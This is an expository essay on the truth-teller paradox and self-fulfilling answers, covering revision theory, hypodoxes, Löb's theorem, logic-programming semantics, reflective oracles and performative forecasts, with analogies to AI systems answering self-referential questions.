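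Gupta and Belnap call a sentence categorically true if it settles on "true" in every revision sequence, and categorically false if it settles on "false" in every one. τ is neither, because it settles in every sequence but on different values in different sequences. It still doesn't lack a truth value, since it has one throughout each sequence.

On this theory, only the starting guess can settle τ, and revising the guess gives us no evidence about whether it was a good one. A system that drafts "yes" in reply to the yes-question and then checks its draft will find nothing wrong, however often it checks, and the same would be true of "no". (A system that learns from the results of its own forecasts can preserve a starting value in much the same way.)

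### Whether the other facts fix what is true

Most people would accept that whether "Snow is white" is true depends only on what the words mean and what colour snow is. The general version of this idea, which philosophers call the supervenience of semantics, is that the ordinary facts and the meanings of the words that have nothing to do with truth together determine the semantic facts.

In 1988 Michael Kremer used τ to argue that Kripke's theory is incompatible with this idea. The status of τ differs between fixed points, although the ordinary facts are the same in all of them. If each fixed point is an acceptable interpretation of "true", those facts do not determine the status of τ.

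Someone could reply that only one fixed point is correct, perhaps the smallest. Michael Kremer's answer was that this adds something to the concept of truth. Every fixed point obeys the rule that Kripke's learner follows, so someone who insists on the smallest one is relying on a further rule. Kremer and Rivello (2023), in *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth*, report that Kripke endorsed this understanding of his theory in correspondence. (The Kremer who co-wrote the *Notes* is Philip.)

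Gupta and Belnap try to save supervenience by identifying the meaning of "true" in a given situation with the revision rule, which takes us from any hypothesis to the next. The ordinary facts fix this rule, which is all supervenience then requires. For τ, the rule keeps whatever value we started with, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the concept of truth determines nothing more here.

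Aladdin Yaqūb accepted most of this theory but drew the opposite conclusion, that truth does not supervene on the ordinary facts. In his 1993 book, he argued that revision cannot begin until we posit a starting set of truths, and the ordinary facts don't supply one. Kremer and Rivello add that even the facts and a starting hypothesis together may not fix a whole revision sequence, because of the choices at limit stages such as ω.

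Both sides agree about how τ behaves, and much of the dispute is over what supervenience is supposed to cover. By analogy, if a program prints whatever number is in a certain memory cell, its code fixes how the output depends on the memory but not what the output is. Gupta and Belnap's answer seems right about whatever corresponds to the code in τ's case, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether τ is true.

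This dispute doesn't carry over to an AI system's reply. The system's weights, its prompt and any random numbers it uses together determine whether it replies "yes", and these are ordinary physical facts, like the contents of a memory cell. There is no memory cell in which to look up the truth value of τ.

### Eldridge-Smith's hypodoxes

Peter Eldridge-Smith thinks that τ is either true or not true and that no principle we accept tells us which. He coined the word "hypodox" for puzzles like this. In *Defusing a Paradox to a Hypodox*, he defines a hypodox roughly as something that the principles we accept leave open, where we could consistently add one principle that settles it one way or a different one that settles it the other way. The definition also requires that nobody has accepted such a principle, usually because nobody has justified one. *Set-Theoretic Hypodoxes and co-Russell's Paradox*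 (2024) calls this definition rather vague, and it does depend heavily on what counts as an accepted principle.

One of Eldridge-Smith's examples is the 21st birthday of someone born on 29 February. That year has no 29 February, so the birthday could fall on 28 February or 1 March. A legislature could choose one of these dates, and that date would be correct because the legislature chose it. It is less clear whether anyone could settle τ's truth value by decree, since we don't usually think a sentence can be made true that way.

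It may seem surprising that our principles about truth leave τ open. The main one, the T-schema, is that "p" is true if and only if p. It connects the truth of "Snow is white" to snow. But for τ it gives us nothing that we don't already have from logic:

1. τ is true if and only if τ is true. (This is a truth of logic.)
2. τ is the sentence "τ is true". (This is how we introduced τ.)
3. So "τ is true" is true if and only if τ is true.

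Line 3 is what the T-schema implies about τ, and we reached it without using the T-schema.

To settle τ we would need a further principle, and Eldridge-Smith describes two candidates. The first is that a sentence like τ is false because nothing in the world makes it true. The second is that it is true because nothing makes it false. Either would settle τ, so someone who favours one has to justify it and show what is wrong with the other. The first is probably closer to how people treat unsupported claims in ordinary life, but it doesn't work for λ, since if λ is false then it is also true.

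Philosophers have defended nearly every possible verdict on the truth-teller. Billon (2018), in *Paradoxical hypodoxes*, cites Joseph Smith for the view that it is true, and Graham Priest and Yablo, among others, for the view that it is false. Billon lists Stephen Read under both "false" and "neither", for two papers from the same year. Jc Beall has tentatively suggested that it is both true and false. Specialists would probably not disagree this much if an accepted principle decided the matter.

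### When adding a principle makes things worse

A new principle can also turn a hypodox into a paradox. Billon mentions a pair of sentences that illustrates this well:

- L₁: L₂ is not true.
- L₂: L₁ is not true.

We can consistently say that L₁ is true and L₂ is not, or the reverse. Since the two sentences are built in the same way, we may want to add the principle that they must have the same value. This principle rules out both consistent options and leaves only inconsistent ones. If both sentences are true, then what each says about the other is false, and if neither is true, then what each says about the other is true.

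AI systems can produce this problem without anyone adopting a principle. Suppose we ask each of two systems "Will the other system answer no?", and each must reply "yes" or "no". Both are correct if one says "yes" and the other says "no", which can happen in two ways. But if the systems are identical and use no randomness, their answers must match, and matching answers are always wrong. Two "yes" answers are wrong because neither system answered "no", and two "no" answers are wrong because both did.

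Chris Mortensen and Graham Priest argued in 1981 that τ itself is paradoxical. As Billon summarises their argument, there is no proof that τ is true and no proof that it is false, which gives us reason to think it is neither. Yet there is a proof that it is one or the other. If τ is neither, then it is not true. But τ says that it is true, so what it says is not the case, and τ is therefore false.

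Eldridge-Smith uses this as an example of a hypodox that becomes a paradox when a principle is added, in this case that τ is neither true nor false. This seems right. For Mortensen and Priest, settling τ would take a proof of one value that did not come with an equally good case against it. It is plausible that no proof settles τ, but it does not follow that τ has no value unless truth always requires a proof. Many people would reject that requirement for arithmetic, where they think a statement can be true even if we can't prove it. Mortensen and Priest have a better case with τ than with arithmetic, since it is hard to see what apart from a proof could make τ true. Still, someone who thinks τ has a value that nothing determines can reject their first step and avoid the contradiction.

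A paradox can also become a hypodox. Eldridge-Smith's *The Liar Hypodox* (2019) restricts three principles used to derive the liar paradox, including the T-schema. With these restrictions, the liar sentence λ becomes a hypodox. It no longer leads to a contradiction, but whether it is true remains open. So whether a sentence is paradoxical or merely open depends partly on which principles we accept.

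### Must all truth-tellers have the same value?

The L₁ and L₂ example relied on the idea that sentences built alike should have the same value. Billon (2013), in *The Truth-Tellers Paradox*, applies a similar idea to truth-tellers and argues that it leads to a contradiction. His first argument is that a truth-teller's value should depend on the fact that it says of itself that it is true. All truth-tellers do this, so they must all have the same value. His second is that this fact can't determine the value, because truth-tellers differ in value. Billon thinks the two arguments are equally strong. He also thinks the problem arises for some sentences that are not intuitively ungrounded. If so, we couldn't avoid it by setting ungrounded sentences aside.

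Kripke's theory gives the second argument only limited support. Truth-tellers are independent of one another, so the rule for "true" allows their values to differ, but Billon needs the stronger claim that some of them do differ.

We can test Billon's first argument on two identical systems, free of randomness, that each receive the yes-question. They must give the same answer, which looks like what the argument predicts, but they agree because they have the same weights and prompt. If we replace one with a system trained to say "no" whenever both replies would be correct, the two may give different answers to the same question, and both will still be right.

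So the question alone doesn't make the answers the same, and the first argument fails for answers. It has more force for sentences. Two systems can differ in their training, but two copies of "This sentence is true" don't seem to differ in any way that could affect their truth, so we would have no explanation for one being true and the other false.

One could accept this, as we accept that two fair coins may land differently, though the comparison is imperfect because the coins undergo different tosses. But even if we accept Billon's first argument in full, it shows only that all truth-tellers have the same value. They could still all be true or all be false. Billon holds that settling which would require finding something in what a truth-teller says about itself that explains its value, and his second argument is meant to show that nothing does.

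### A definition with too many solutions

Most philosophers think that τ is odd but less troubling than λ, since it does not lead to a contradiction. Billon disagrees. In his 2018 paper he counts as a paradox any apparently valid argument from apparently acceptable premises to an apparently unacceptable conclusion, and he argues that there is one for τ. (This use of "paradox" is wider than Kripke's, which τ clearly doesn't meet.)

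His clearest example starts with a list of all the real numbers that we can define in a finite number of words. We then define a number α between 0 and 1 whose i-th decimal digit is the i-th decimal digit of the i-th number on the list. This definition uses a finite number of words, so α is itself on the list, say in position n. Its n-th digit is therefore the n-th digit of the n-th number, which is α. The definition requires only that this digit equal itself, so any of the ten digits fits.

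We can vary the definition by applying a function g to each digit before copying it, keeping only the last digit of any result above 9. The n-th digit d must then satisfy d = g(d).

| Rule for each digit | Condition on the n-th digit | Digits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | d = d + 1 | none |
| Copy | d = d | all ten |
| Double and add 1 | d = 2d + 1 | only 9 |

Adding 1 gives the paradox that Jules Richard published in 1905. Copying gives a counterpart that resembles τ. The third rule is just as circular, but it causes no trouble at this digit because twice 9 plus 1 is 19, which ends in 9.

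Billon argues that a successful definition of a number picks out exactly one number. Richard's definition seems perfectly clear, so we have good reason to expect that at least one digit fits it, but none does. The copying definition seems just as clear, so we have good reason to expect that at most one digit fits it, but all ten do.

He then applies this to τ, which we define as the sentence "τ is true". For this purpose, a sentence with a fixed meaning consists of some words and a truth value, so the definition should fix both. It fixes the words, but the value of "τ is true" is by definition the value of τ, so the definition only sets the value of τ equal to itself. Only one value should fit, but true and false both do, while neither fits λ.

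Billon claims only that the truth-teller τ is "nearly as paradoxical" as the liar λ. We can derive a contradiction from λ by assuming that "λ is false" has the opposite value to λ. Deriving one from τ requires a stronger assumption, that the value of "τ is true" is *defined* as the value of τ, because a mere equation can have two solutions without contradiction. Billon thinks this assumption is roughly as plausible as the first but admits that one could quibble with it.

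If he is right, then calling τ true, false, or neither doesn't solve the problem. Adding a third value, ½, helps with λ, because 1 − ½ = ½ and so one value now fits. It makes the problem with τ worse, because three values now fit instead of two. Saying that the definition of τ fails to pick out any meaningful sentence doesn't help either, because the problem was having too many candidates. Billon suggests that someone who says the definition of λ picks out no meaningful sentence should say that the definition of τ picks out more than one.

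The revision theory does block the argument. Gupta and Belnap attach a step number to each use of a circular definition, so the value of τ at step i is its value at step i − 1. This rule doesn't require that only one value fit. The same change blocks the argument about λ.

The weakest premise is that a definition we understand must give a sentence exactly one truth value. Billon admits that "let c be the number equal to c" fails harmlessly, because nobody would expect it to pick out one number. He thinks τ is different because it is a grammatical sentence that we understand. But we also understand what Dean and Nixon say about each other, and whether their remarks have determinate values depends on what else they have said. So it isn't obvious that understanding a sentence entitles us to expect a single value. A developer who wrote the specification "output whatever you output" would probably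 conclude that it was incomplete, and I think most people would say the same about τ. On Billon's account, we haven't settled τ until we explain why its definition allows two values when it should allow one.

Eldridge-Smith (2025), in *Generic Definitions of ‘Paradox’ and ‘Hypodox’*, still treats the two as distinct. But by his own definitions, whether something is a hypodox depends on which principles we accept. Under Billon's principles about definitions, τ leads to a contradiction and is a paradox. Eldridge-Smith and Billon therefore disagree mainly about those principles.

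### The knight who says "I always tell the truth"

Some sentences that resemble τ seem to have an obvious value. In Raymond Smullyan's logic puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A knight who says "I always tell the truth" is surely right, but Yablo points out that on the standard theories what he says isn't true.

Suppose that the knight's only other statements are "Ice is cold" and "Jello isn't hot", which are both true. Call his claim to honesty H. It amounts to:

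"Ice is cold" is true, and "Jello isn't hot" is true, and H is true.

The first two parts are true, so H is true if and only if H is true, which is the condition we had for τ. If H is false, then the knight does not always tell the truth, because the knight said H.

In Kripke's theory, H is ungrounded, and it isn't even intrinsically true, because it is false in some fixed points. In Gupta's theory, H is true in some revision sequences and false in others. In Herzberger's theory, H is false because he starts from the hypothesis that nothing is true, which makes H false at step 1. By step 2 the hypothesis is correct about ice and jello, but H is still false because it also requires H to have been true at the previous step. Even if the initial hypothesis were that H is true, being wrong about ice at the start would make H false at every later step.

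Yablo considers two ways of weakening what the knight says. The knight could mean that all his *other* statements are true, but that would sound like a trickster's way of exempting his claim to be honest. Or he could mean that all his statements that have a truth value are true, but then someone who uttered only liar and truth-teller sentences could make the same claim.

Instead, Yablo leaves H unchanged and looks at what it depends on. For H to be true, the statements about ice and jello have to be true, and so does H. If we trace these requirements, we keep coming back to H, but each time we also find a short path to a fact about ice. Yablo calls a case for a verdict *tethered* if every step in it has a path like this to the facts. For H to be false, one of its three parts must be false. The first two are true, so H could only be false because H is false, and tracing that requirement never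 leads to a fact. The case for calling τ true and the case for calling it false are both untethered for the same reason.

His final proposal is to count a sentence as true, in a special sense, if there is a consistent tethered case for its truth and none for its falsity. He added each part of this condition to deal with counterexamples to simpler versions.

| Sentence | Consistent tethered case for "true"? | Consistent tethered case for "false"? | Counts as true? |
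|---|---|---|---|
| H, if the knight's other statements are true | yes | no | yes |
| τ | no | no | no |
| Ice is cold, and τ | no | no | no |
| "Everything I say is false", if my only other statement is false | no | no | no |
| N₁: "N₂ is false and ice is cold" | yes | yes | no |

The third sentence contains a fact, but its second half is τ, which never reaches a fact. The fourth is tethered but also paradoxical. Any case for its truth has to treat it as false at some point. N₁ is one of a pair devised by Vann McGee, in which N₂ says that N₁ is false and ice is cold. Only one of them can be true and there is no reason to favour either, so Yablo must also require that there is no equally good case for a sentence's falsity.

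The drawback is that H is not true outright. Yablo says that it is true *about the facts*, a weaker status that an ungrounded sentence can have. But the knight meant that everything he says is plainly true, so we are crediting him with less than he claimed. Someone who thinks he is obviously right will see this as a partial success, while a defender of Kripke's theory could say that our intuition only supported "true about the facts" in the first place.

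For Yablo, the ordinary facts settle H in this weaker sense, but they could not settle τ, because τ doesn't depend on any. The distinction matters for the chatbot version of Moore's question, which asks whether all its answers in the conversation have been correct, including this one. If its earlier answers were all correct, "yes" has the structure of H, and the record of the conversation gives the chatbot a reason to prefer "yes" to "no". If this is the first question, there is no record, and "yes" is a plain truth-teller. Oddly, a single correct remark about the weather would change its status. The chatbot can also say that all its *earlier* answers were correct, an option that Yablo thought unworthy of a knight but that probably tells the user what they wanted to know.

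## How proofs and programs answer when the question refers to itself

Even if nothing in the world makes τ true or false, a machine that evaluates τ must do something. On one view, the procedure the machine follows settles its answer to a circular question, and we need to know nothing more. We can test this view by putting the same circular question to a program that runs itself, a search for proofs, a set of logical rules and an idealised oracle.

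### A program that runs itself

The most direct way for a program to predict its own answer is to run a copy of itself and return the copy's output. The copy then runs another copy, and so on, so none of them ever returns an answer. The same happens if the program returns the opposite of its copy's output. These two programs correspond to the truth-teller and the liar, neither of which has a truth value in Kripke's smallest fixed point.

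Computer scientists often describe the answer of a program that never stops as having no truth value. Naish and Søndergaard (2013), in *Truth versus Information in Logic Programming*, associate the third value in two well-known three-valued theories with non-termination. *Stratified, weak stratified and three-valued semantics* gives the example of a Pascal program that checks the condition "P and Q", where P is false and the calculation of Q never ends. In many versions of Pascal the check never ends, although under the Kleene rules "P and Q" is false if either half is false. A machine that evaluated P and Q in parallel, and stopped at the first "false", would follow the Kleene rules.

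Real computers don't run forever, so a developer might add a rule that the thousandth nested copy stops and returns "no". The copy that called it then returns "no" too, and so on up to the original program. Every prediction is correct. If the developer had chosen "yes" as the default, every copy would have returned "yes", and every prediction would still have been correct. So the developer's choice of default alone determines the procedure's answer.

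### "This sentence is provable"

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that says it is provable in a formal system, such as the standard axioms for arithmetic. Arithmetic can refer to its own sentences because we can give each one a code number. Let □φ mean "φ is provable", and let η be Henkin's sentence, so the system proves "η if and only if □η".

At first η looks like a truth-teller. If it is provable, then things are as it says. If it isn't provable, then it is false, and it seems only right that the system does not prove it. But in 1955 Martin Löb showed that η is provable. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, set out his argument, which rests on a result now called Löb's theorem:

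If the system proves "if □φ, then φ", then the system proves φ.

We might have expected a system to accept "if I can prove φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. According to the theorem, it can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway. The proof of the theorem uses three facts about provability:

- If the system proves φ, it also proves □φ.
- The system proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ.
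- The system proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

Suppose the system proves □φ → φ. Take a sentence ψ that says "if ψ is provable, then φ". The system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose □ψ.
2. Since ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, we get □(□ψ → φ).
3. From line 1 and the third fact, we get □□ψ.
4. From lines 2 and 3 and the second fact, we get □φ.
5. Since □φ → φ, we get φ.
6. So □ψ → φ, which no longer depends on the supposition. This is what ψ says, so we have proved ψ.
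7. By the first fact, we get □ψ.
8. From lines 6 and 7, we get φ.

For Henkin's sentence, "if □η, then η" is one half of the equivalence we started with, so the system proves η. The assumption that η is unprovable seemed consistent only because we hadn't worked out enough of its consequences.

We can use the same argument to build a system that answers the yes-question. Suppose the system goes through every proof in arithmetic, one after another, and says "yes" if it finds a proof that it will say "yes". Let Y be the statement that it says "yes". Anyone who can read its code can prove "if □Y, then Y", because the search will reach any proof of Y that exists. By Löb's theorem, Y is provable, so the search finds a proof and the system says "yes". The system needs no outside information, though the search may take a very long time.

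But if the developer builds the system to look for a proof that it will say "no", and to say "no" when it finds one, then by the same argument it will say "no". Löb's theorem explains why the search succeeds, but the developer determined the answer by choosing what the system looks for.

The theorem also covers a sentence discussed in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023). The sentence states that the system can either prove or refute that same sentence. If it is provable, then what it states is true, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. This resembles the question "Will you answer this question with a yes or a no?", to which "yes" is the only correct answer.

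### Why truth is different

The condition that singles out η for provability doesn't single out any sentence when applied to truth. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) point out in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* that "0 = 0" and "0 = 1" are each equivalent to the statement that they are true. For provability, "0 = 1" fails this test. For it to pass, the system would have to prove that "0 = 1" is unprovable. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind can't do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

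We also can't replace "provable" with "true" in Löb's argument. "If φ is true, then φ" is supposed to hold for every φ, including "0 = 1". A system that accepted this, and also accepted the three facts about provability for truth, would prove that 0 = 1.

Arithmetic can't define truth for all its own sentences, but it can define truth for limited classes of sentences. A Σ₁ sentence says that there is a number with some property that a computer could check, and a Π₁ sentence says that every number has such a property. Each class has its own truth-teller, which says of itself that it is a true sentence of that class. According to *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (Halbach 2021), the natural Σ₁ truth-teller is refutable and the natural Π₁ truth-teller is provable.

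Roughly, this is because the Σ₁ truth-teller is true only if some number is a witness for it, and any witness would have to encode a smaller witness for the same sentence. There can't be a smallest witness, so there are no witnesses, and the sentence is false. A counterexample to the Π₁ truth-teller would likewise have to encode a smaller counterexample, so there are no counterexamples, and the sentence is true. These two arguments are close to Eldridge-Smith's two candidate principles for settling τ, and in arithmetic, which one applies depends on the sentence's form.

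### How the result depends on the coding

These verdicts depend on how truth is defined, and two definitions that agree on every Σ₁ sentence can still give truth-tellers with opposite values. Halbach describes an example from Vann McGee that uses provability in a weak fragment of arithmetic. Full arithmetic can prove that a Σ₁ sentence is true if and only if the fragment proves it, so "provable in the fragment" also defines Σ₁ truth. But a truth-teller built from this definition is a Henkin sentence, so it is provable by Löb's theorem.

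Georg Kreisel had raised a similar worry about provability in 1953, before Löb's proof. He replied to Henkin that the answer depends on which formula we use to express "provable". Henkin then suggested a simpler version of Kreisel's example. Let s be a name for this sentence:

s is not identical to s, and s is provable.

Let s be a sentence that says "s is not identical to s, and s is provable." The system refutes s, because everything is identical to itself. Call a sentence *provable\** if it is not identical to s and it is provable. If the system is consistent, it can't prove s, so the provable\* sentences are exactly the provable ones. But "s is provable\*", written out in full, is s. So s says of itself that it is provable\*, and the system refutes it.

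Henkin did not accept this as an answer to his question. He thought that a formula with an exception or addition written into it expresses a different proposition from "x is provable", even if it applies to the same sentences. Löb's theorem supports him to some extent, because the second of the three facts in the proof does not hold for provability\*, as Halbach and Visser note.

The trick also depends on how s came to refer to itself. Halbach points out that if we apply Gödel's standard method for constructing self-referential sentences to "provable\*", we get a different sentence that also says of itself that it is provable\*, and the system proves it. But always using the standard method doesn't remove the problem. Albert Visser found a formula that applies to exactly the provable sentences and for which the standard method gives a refutable sentence. Lavinia Picollo found another for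 which it gives a sentence the system can neither prove nor refute.

Grabmayr and colleagues look for conditions that would exclude Kreisel's example without excluding ordinary self-reference. One condition is that the construction must be uniform, meaning that it carries out the same steps on every formula. This isn't enough, because someone can rig the code numbers instead. So they also require the system of names to be well-founded, which roughly means that if we go from an expression to the expressions named inside it, and so on, we must eventually stop. The two conditions together rule out Kreisel's example. *Self-reference Upfront* (2020), which studies code numbers with self-reference built in, also concludes that self-reference in arithmetic is more sensitive to coding than logicians usually believe.

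None of this affects the outcome for ordinary provability, because Löb's theorem covers every sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability. If a developer specifies "say yes if you can prove that you will say yes", the details of the implementation don't change the answer. But if the specification is "say yes if it is true that you will say yes", two programmers could both follow it and produce systems that give different answers.

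### The rule "p if p"

In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. The simplest circular program has no facts and a single rule, "p if p". Computer scientists have several theories of what logic programs mean, and those theories give this program different meanings.

*Fitting's semantics*, also called Kripke-Kleene semantics, builds up truths and falsehoods in stages, as Kripke's construction does. Since we can't evaluate p before we have evaluated p, p stays undefined.

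*Clark's completion* turns the rule into "p if and only if p", on the assumption that the programmer has listed every way p could be true. This formula has two models, one in which p is true and one in which it is false.

The *well-founded semantics* makes every statement in an unfounded set false. A set of statements is unfounded if every rule that could establish one of them has a condition that is already false or that requires a member of the set to be true. The only rule for p requires p, so the set containing only p is unfounded, and p is false.

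The *stable-model semantics* starts with a guess about which statements are true. It uses the guess to check conditions containing "not", then derives everything else from scratch. A guess is stable if we get back exactly what we guessed. We can't derive p from scratch under either guess, so only the guess that p is false is stable.

In *Founded Semantics and Constraint Semantics of Logic Rules*, Liu and Stoller (2016) compare these theories on small programs, including the following four.

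| Rules | Fitting | Clark's completion | Well-founded | Stable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p if p | undefined | p true, or p false | p false | p false |
| p if not p | undefined | no model | undefined | no model |
| p if q; q if p | both undefined | both true, or both false | both false | both false |
| p if not q; q if not p | both undefined | one true and one false, either way round | both undefined | one true and one false, either way round |

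The second program corresponds to the liar, and the last to two sentences that each say the other is not true. Making unsupported sentences false doesn't settle which of the two is true, because making either one false supports the other.

There is a good practical reason to make p false. Suppose a program says that a town is reachable from the harbour if there is a road to it from the harbour or from another reachable town. Two inland towns are connected by road only to each other. Each is reachable if the other is, which is the third program in the table. Anyone looking at the map would say that neither is reachable, and the well-founded and stable-model semantics give the same answer. Fitting's semantics leaves it undefined whether either town is reachable.

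Liu and Stoller object that the well-founded semantics uses "false" both for what is false and for some of what we don't know. If the only rule in a hospital's database about a patient's allergy is "allergic if allergic", reporting that the patient is not allergic would be dangerous. They propose that programmers declare whether each statement is certain, meaning that it is false unless the rules establish it. If p is declared certain, it is false; otherwise it is undefined, and a companion semantics lists both possible values.

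This seems right, and it explains why the two examples differ. With the roads, we know the map is complete, so a missing road is evidence that we can't get there. If we encode the yes-question as "the answer is yes if the answer is yes", the well-founded semantics makes the answer "no". That answer is correct once the system gives it, but the lack of outside support was not evidence for it. "Yes" had no more support, and it would also have been correct if the system had given it.

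We could also prefer truth. Fitting (1994), in *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood*, applies the preference for falsehood to Kripke's theory. He describes a class of fixed points in which the truth-teller is false, and notes a similar class that prefers truth. Hitzler notes in *Towards a Systematic Account of Different Semantics for Logic Programs* that the well-founded semantics for logic programs also has a counterpart that prefers truth.

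For the yes-question, the well-founded semantics gives "no", whereas a search for a proof of "yes" gives "yes". The results differ because the logic program can't use p until it has derived p, while the argument for Löb's theorem uses what would follow if a proof existed, before anyone has found one. Both procedures are precise and each gives a single answer, but we need a reason from outside the question to choose between them.

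### Oracles that may answer at random

A program that runs itself never finishes, and neither do two programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they don't. Even if prediction took no time, two deterministic players could not both predict correctly and play to win, because the one who was going to lose would change its choice.

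Their solution is a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. We give it a machine M, which always prints 0 or 1, and a probability p. It replies according to these rules:

- If M prints 1 with probability greater than p, the reply is 1.
- If M prints 1 with probability less than p, the reply is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may reply either way, at random if necessary.

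The paper proves that an oracle exists that follows these rules for every such machine.

The machine described earlier asks the oracle whether it will itself print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints the reply. Let x be the probability that the oracle replies 1. Since the machine copies the reply, it also prints 1 with probability x.

- If x is greater than 1/2, the first rule requires the reply to be 1 every time, so x = 1.
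- If x is less than 1/2, the second rule requires the reply to be 0 every time, so x = 0.
- If x is exactly 1/2, the oracle may reply with any probabilities, including 1/2 each.

So 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent. A value such as 0.7 is not, because it is above 1/2 and the oracle would have to return 1 every time.

For the machine that prints the opposite of the reply, the same rules allow only x = 1/2. Randomness therefore gives the liar its only consistent outcome, but it adds a third to the truth-teller's original two.

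The copying machine's fair coin comes from the number in its question, so it isn't a neutral compromise. If the machine instead asks whether it will print 1 with probability above 0.9, the consistent probabilities of printing 1 are 0, 0.9 and 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues also use the oracle to build agents that choose the action with the better expected result. To compare two actions, an agent queries the oracle about a machine that prints 1 with a probability above 1/2 if action 1 is better and below 1/2 if action 0 is better. If we reward such an agent for answering the yes-question correctly, both answers earn the same amount, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give any reply. The agent could then answer "yes" always, never or 37% of the time, so rewarding accuracy gives us even less control over the answer than we had with the copying machine.

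When several of these agents play a game, their behaviour forms a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The paper also shows that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins. A game in which two drivers each choose a side of the road and want only to match has three: both choose left, both choose right, or both toss fair coins. These correspond to the three solutions for the copying machine. The oracle guarantees that the drivers' expectations are consistent with each other, but which side they drive on depends on which oracle they have.

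Later work has extended what agents can predict about themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs reflective oracles for agents that learn from experience about a universe that may contain them. It proves that at least one such oracle exists for each suitable starting assignment of probabilities to possible universes. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses two variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. One uses a reflective oracle. The other, Self-AIXI, looks only one step ahead. It is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, so it has to predict its own behaviour while it plans.

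No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its replies so that each one eventually stops changing. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) says that this makes reflective oracles in the real world "at least distantly plausible", but it treats the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify. Without that assumption, an agent's oracle may always reply 1 to the copying machine's question while the machine's own oracle always replies 0. The agent will then confidently predict 1 and the machine will print 0, even though both oracles follow the rules.

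## Forecasts that come true whatever they say

A reflective oracle can reply only 0 or 1, though it may choose between them at random. Many forecasters state a probability instead, such as a 70% chance that a bank will fail. If people react to this forecast, the bank's chance of failing may change, and the forecast may become wrong.

If a system announces the probability p for an event, the reaction function g gives the event's actual probability after the announcement, g(p). A report is self-consistent if it is still correct once people have heard it, which means g(p) = p. For an eclipse, g has the same value for every p, and that value is the only self-consistent report.

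### Whether a correct public forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast changes what people do. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in work on election forecasts, showed that a forecast can change what people do and still be accurate. A self-consistent report always exists if g is continuous, which roughly means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the event's probability jump.

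In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. The forecast p runs along the bottom of a square from 0 to 1, and the resulting probability g(p) runs up the side. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the result equals the forecast. The graph of g starts somewhere on the left edge, which is above the diagonal except at the corner, and ends somewhere on the right edge, which is below the diagonal except at the corner. If we draw the graph without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, it must touch the diagonal. Wherever it does, the forecast is self-consistent.

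Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so that if a forecaster announces that she will win with probability p, her actual chance is g(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. Her chance is then 50% if the forecaster announces 80%, 65% if the forecaster announces 50%, and 60% if the forecaster announces 60%.

To find this number, the forecaster has to know g. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that nobody ever finds. The theorem also assumes continuity, but *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics who think real reactions are so rarely continuous that the theorem hardly ever applies. For example, a school that gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50% creates a jump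 at 50%. Uncertainty causes difficulties even in well-behaved economies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

For our purposes, the more important limitation is that the theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent report, when there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, and the chance of a run is

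g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The bank will probably survive if the AI announces 10% and probably fail if it announces 90%, and the AI would be right in both cases.

Palacio-Vera uses the word "trackers" for people who do whatever they expect others to do. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, the forecaster may be able to make a correct forecast in public even when no forecast would be correct if kept private. A system asked the yes-question is in much the same position.

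### One solution for the liar, every number for the truth-teller

We can restate the yes-question and the no-question in terms of probability. Suppose a system announces a probability p that it will answer "yes", then draws its answer at random.

In the counterpart of the liar sentence, the system says "yes" with probability 1 − p, so g(p) = 1 − p. The graph of g is the other diagonal of the square in the drawing. The two diagonals cross only at the centre, so the only self-consistent report is 1/2.

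In the truth-teller's counterpart, a system that announces a probability p of saying "yes" then says "yes" with probability p. So g(p) = p, and every number from 0 to 1 is a self-consistent report.

Allowing probabilities therefore gives the liar the consistent value it lacked, but makes the truth-teller less determinate, because it now has infinitely many consistent values instead of two. Billon's third truth value had a similar effect.

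Most real forecasts fall somewhere between an eclipse and the truth-teller. The examples below are our own. The last column gives the self-consistent report if the event's probability is one percentage point higher for every forecast, up to a maximum of 100%.

| Reaction function | Self-consistent reports | After a push of one point |
|---|---|---|
| g(p) = 0.5 | 50% | 51% |
| g(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p | 50% | 52% |
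| g(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p | 50% | 60% |
| g(p) = 1 − p | 50% | 50.5% |
| g(p) = p | every number | 100% |

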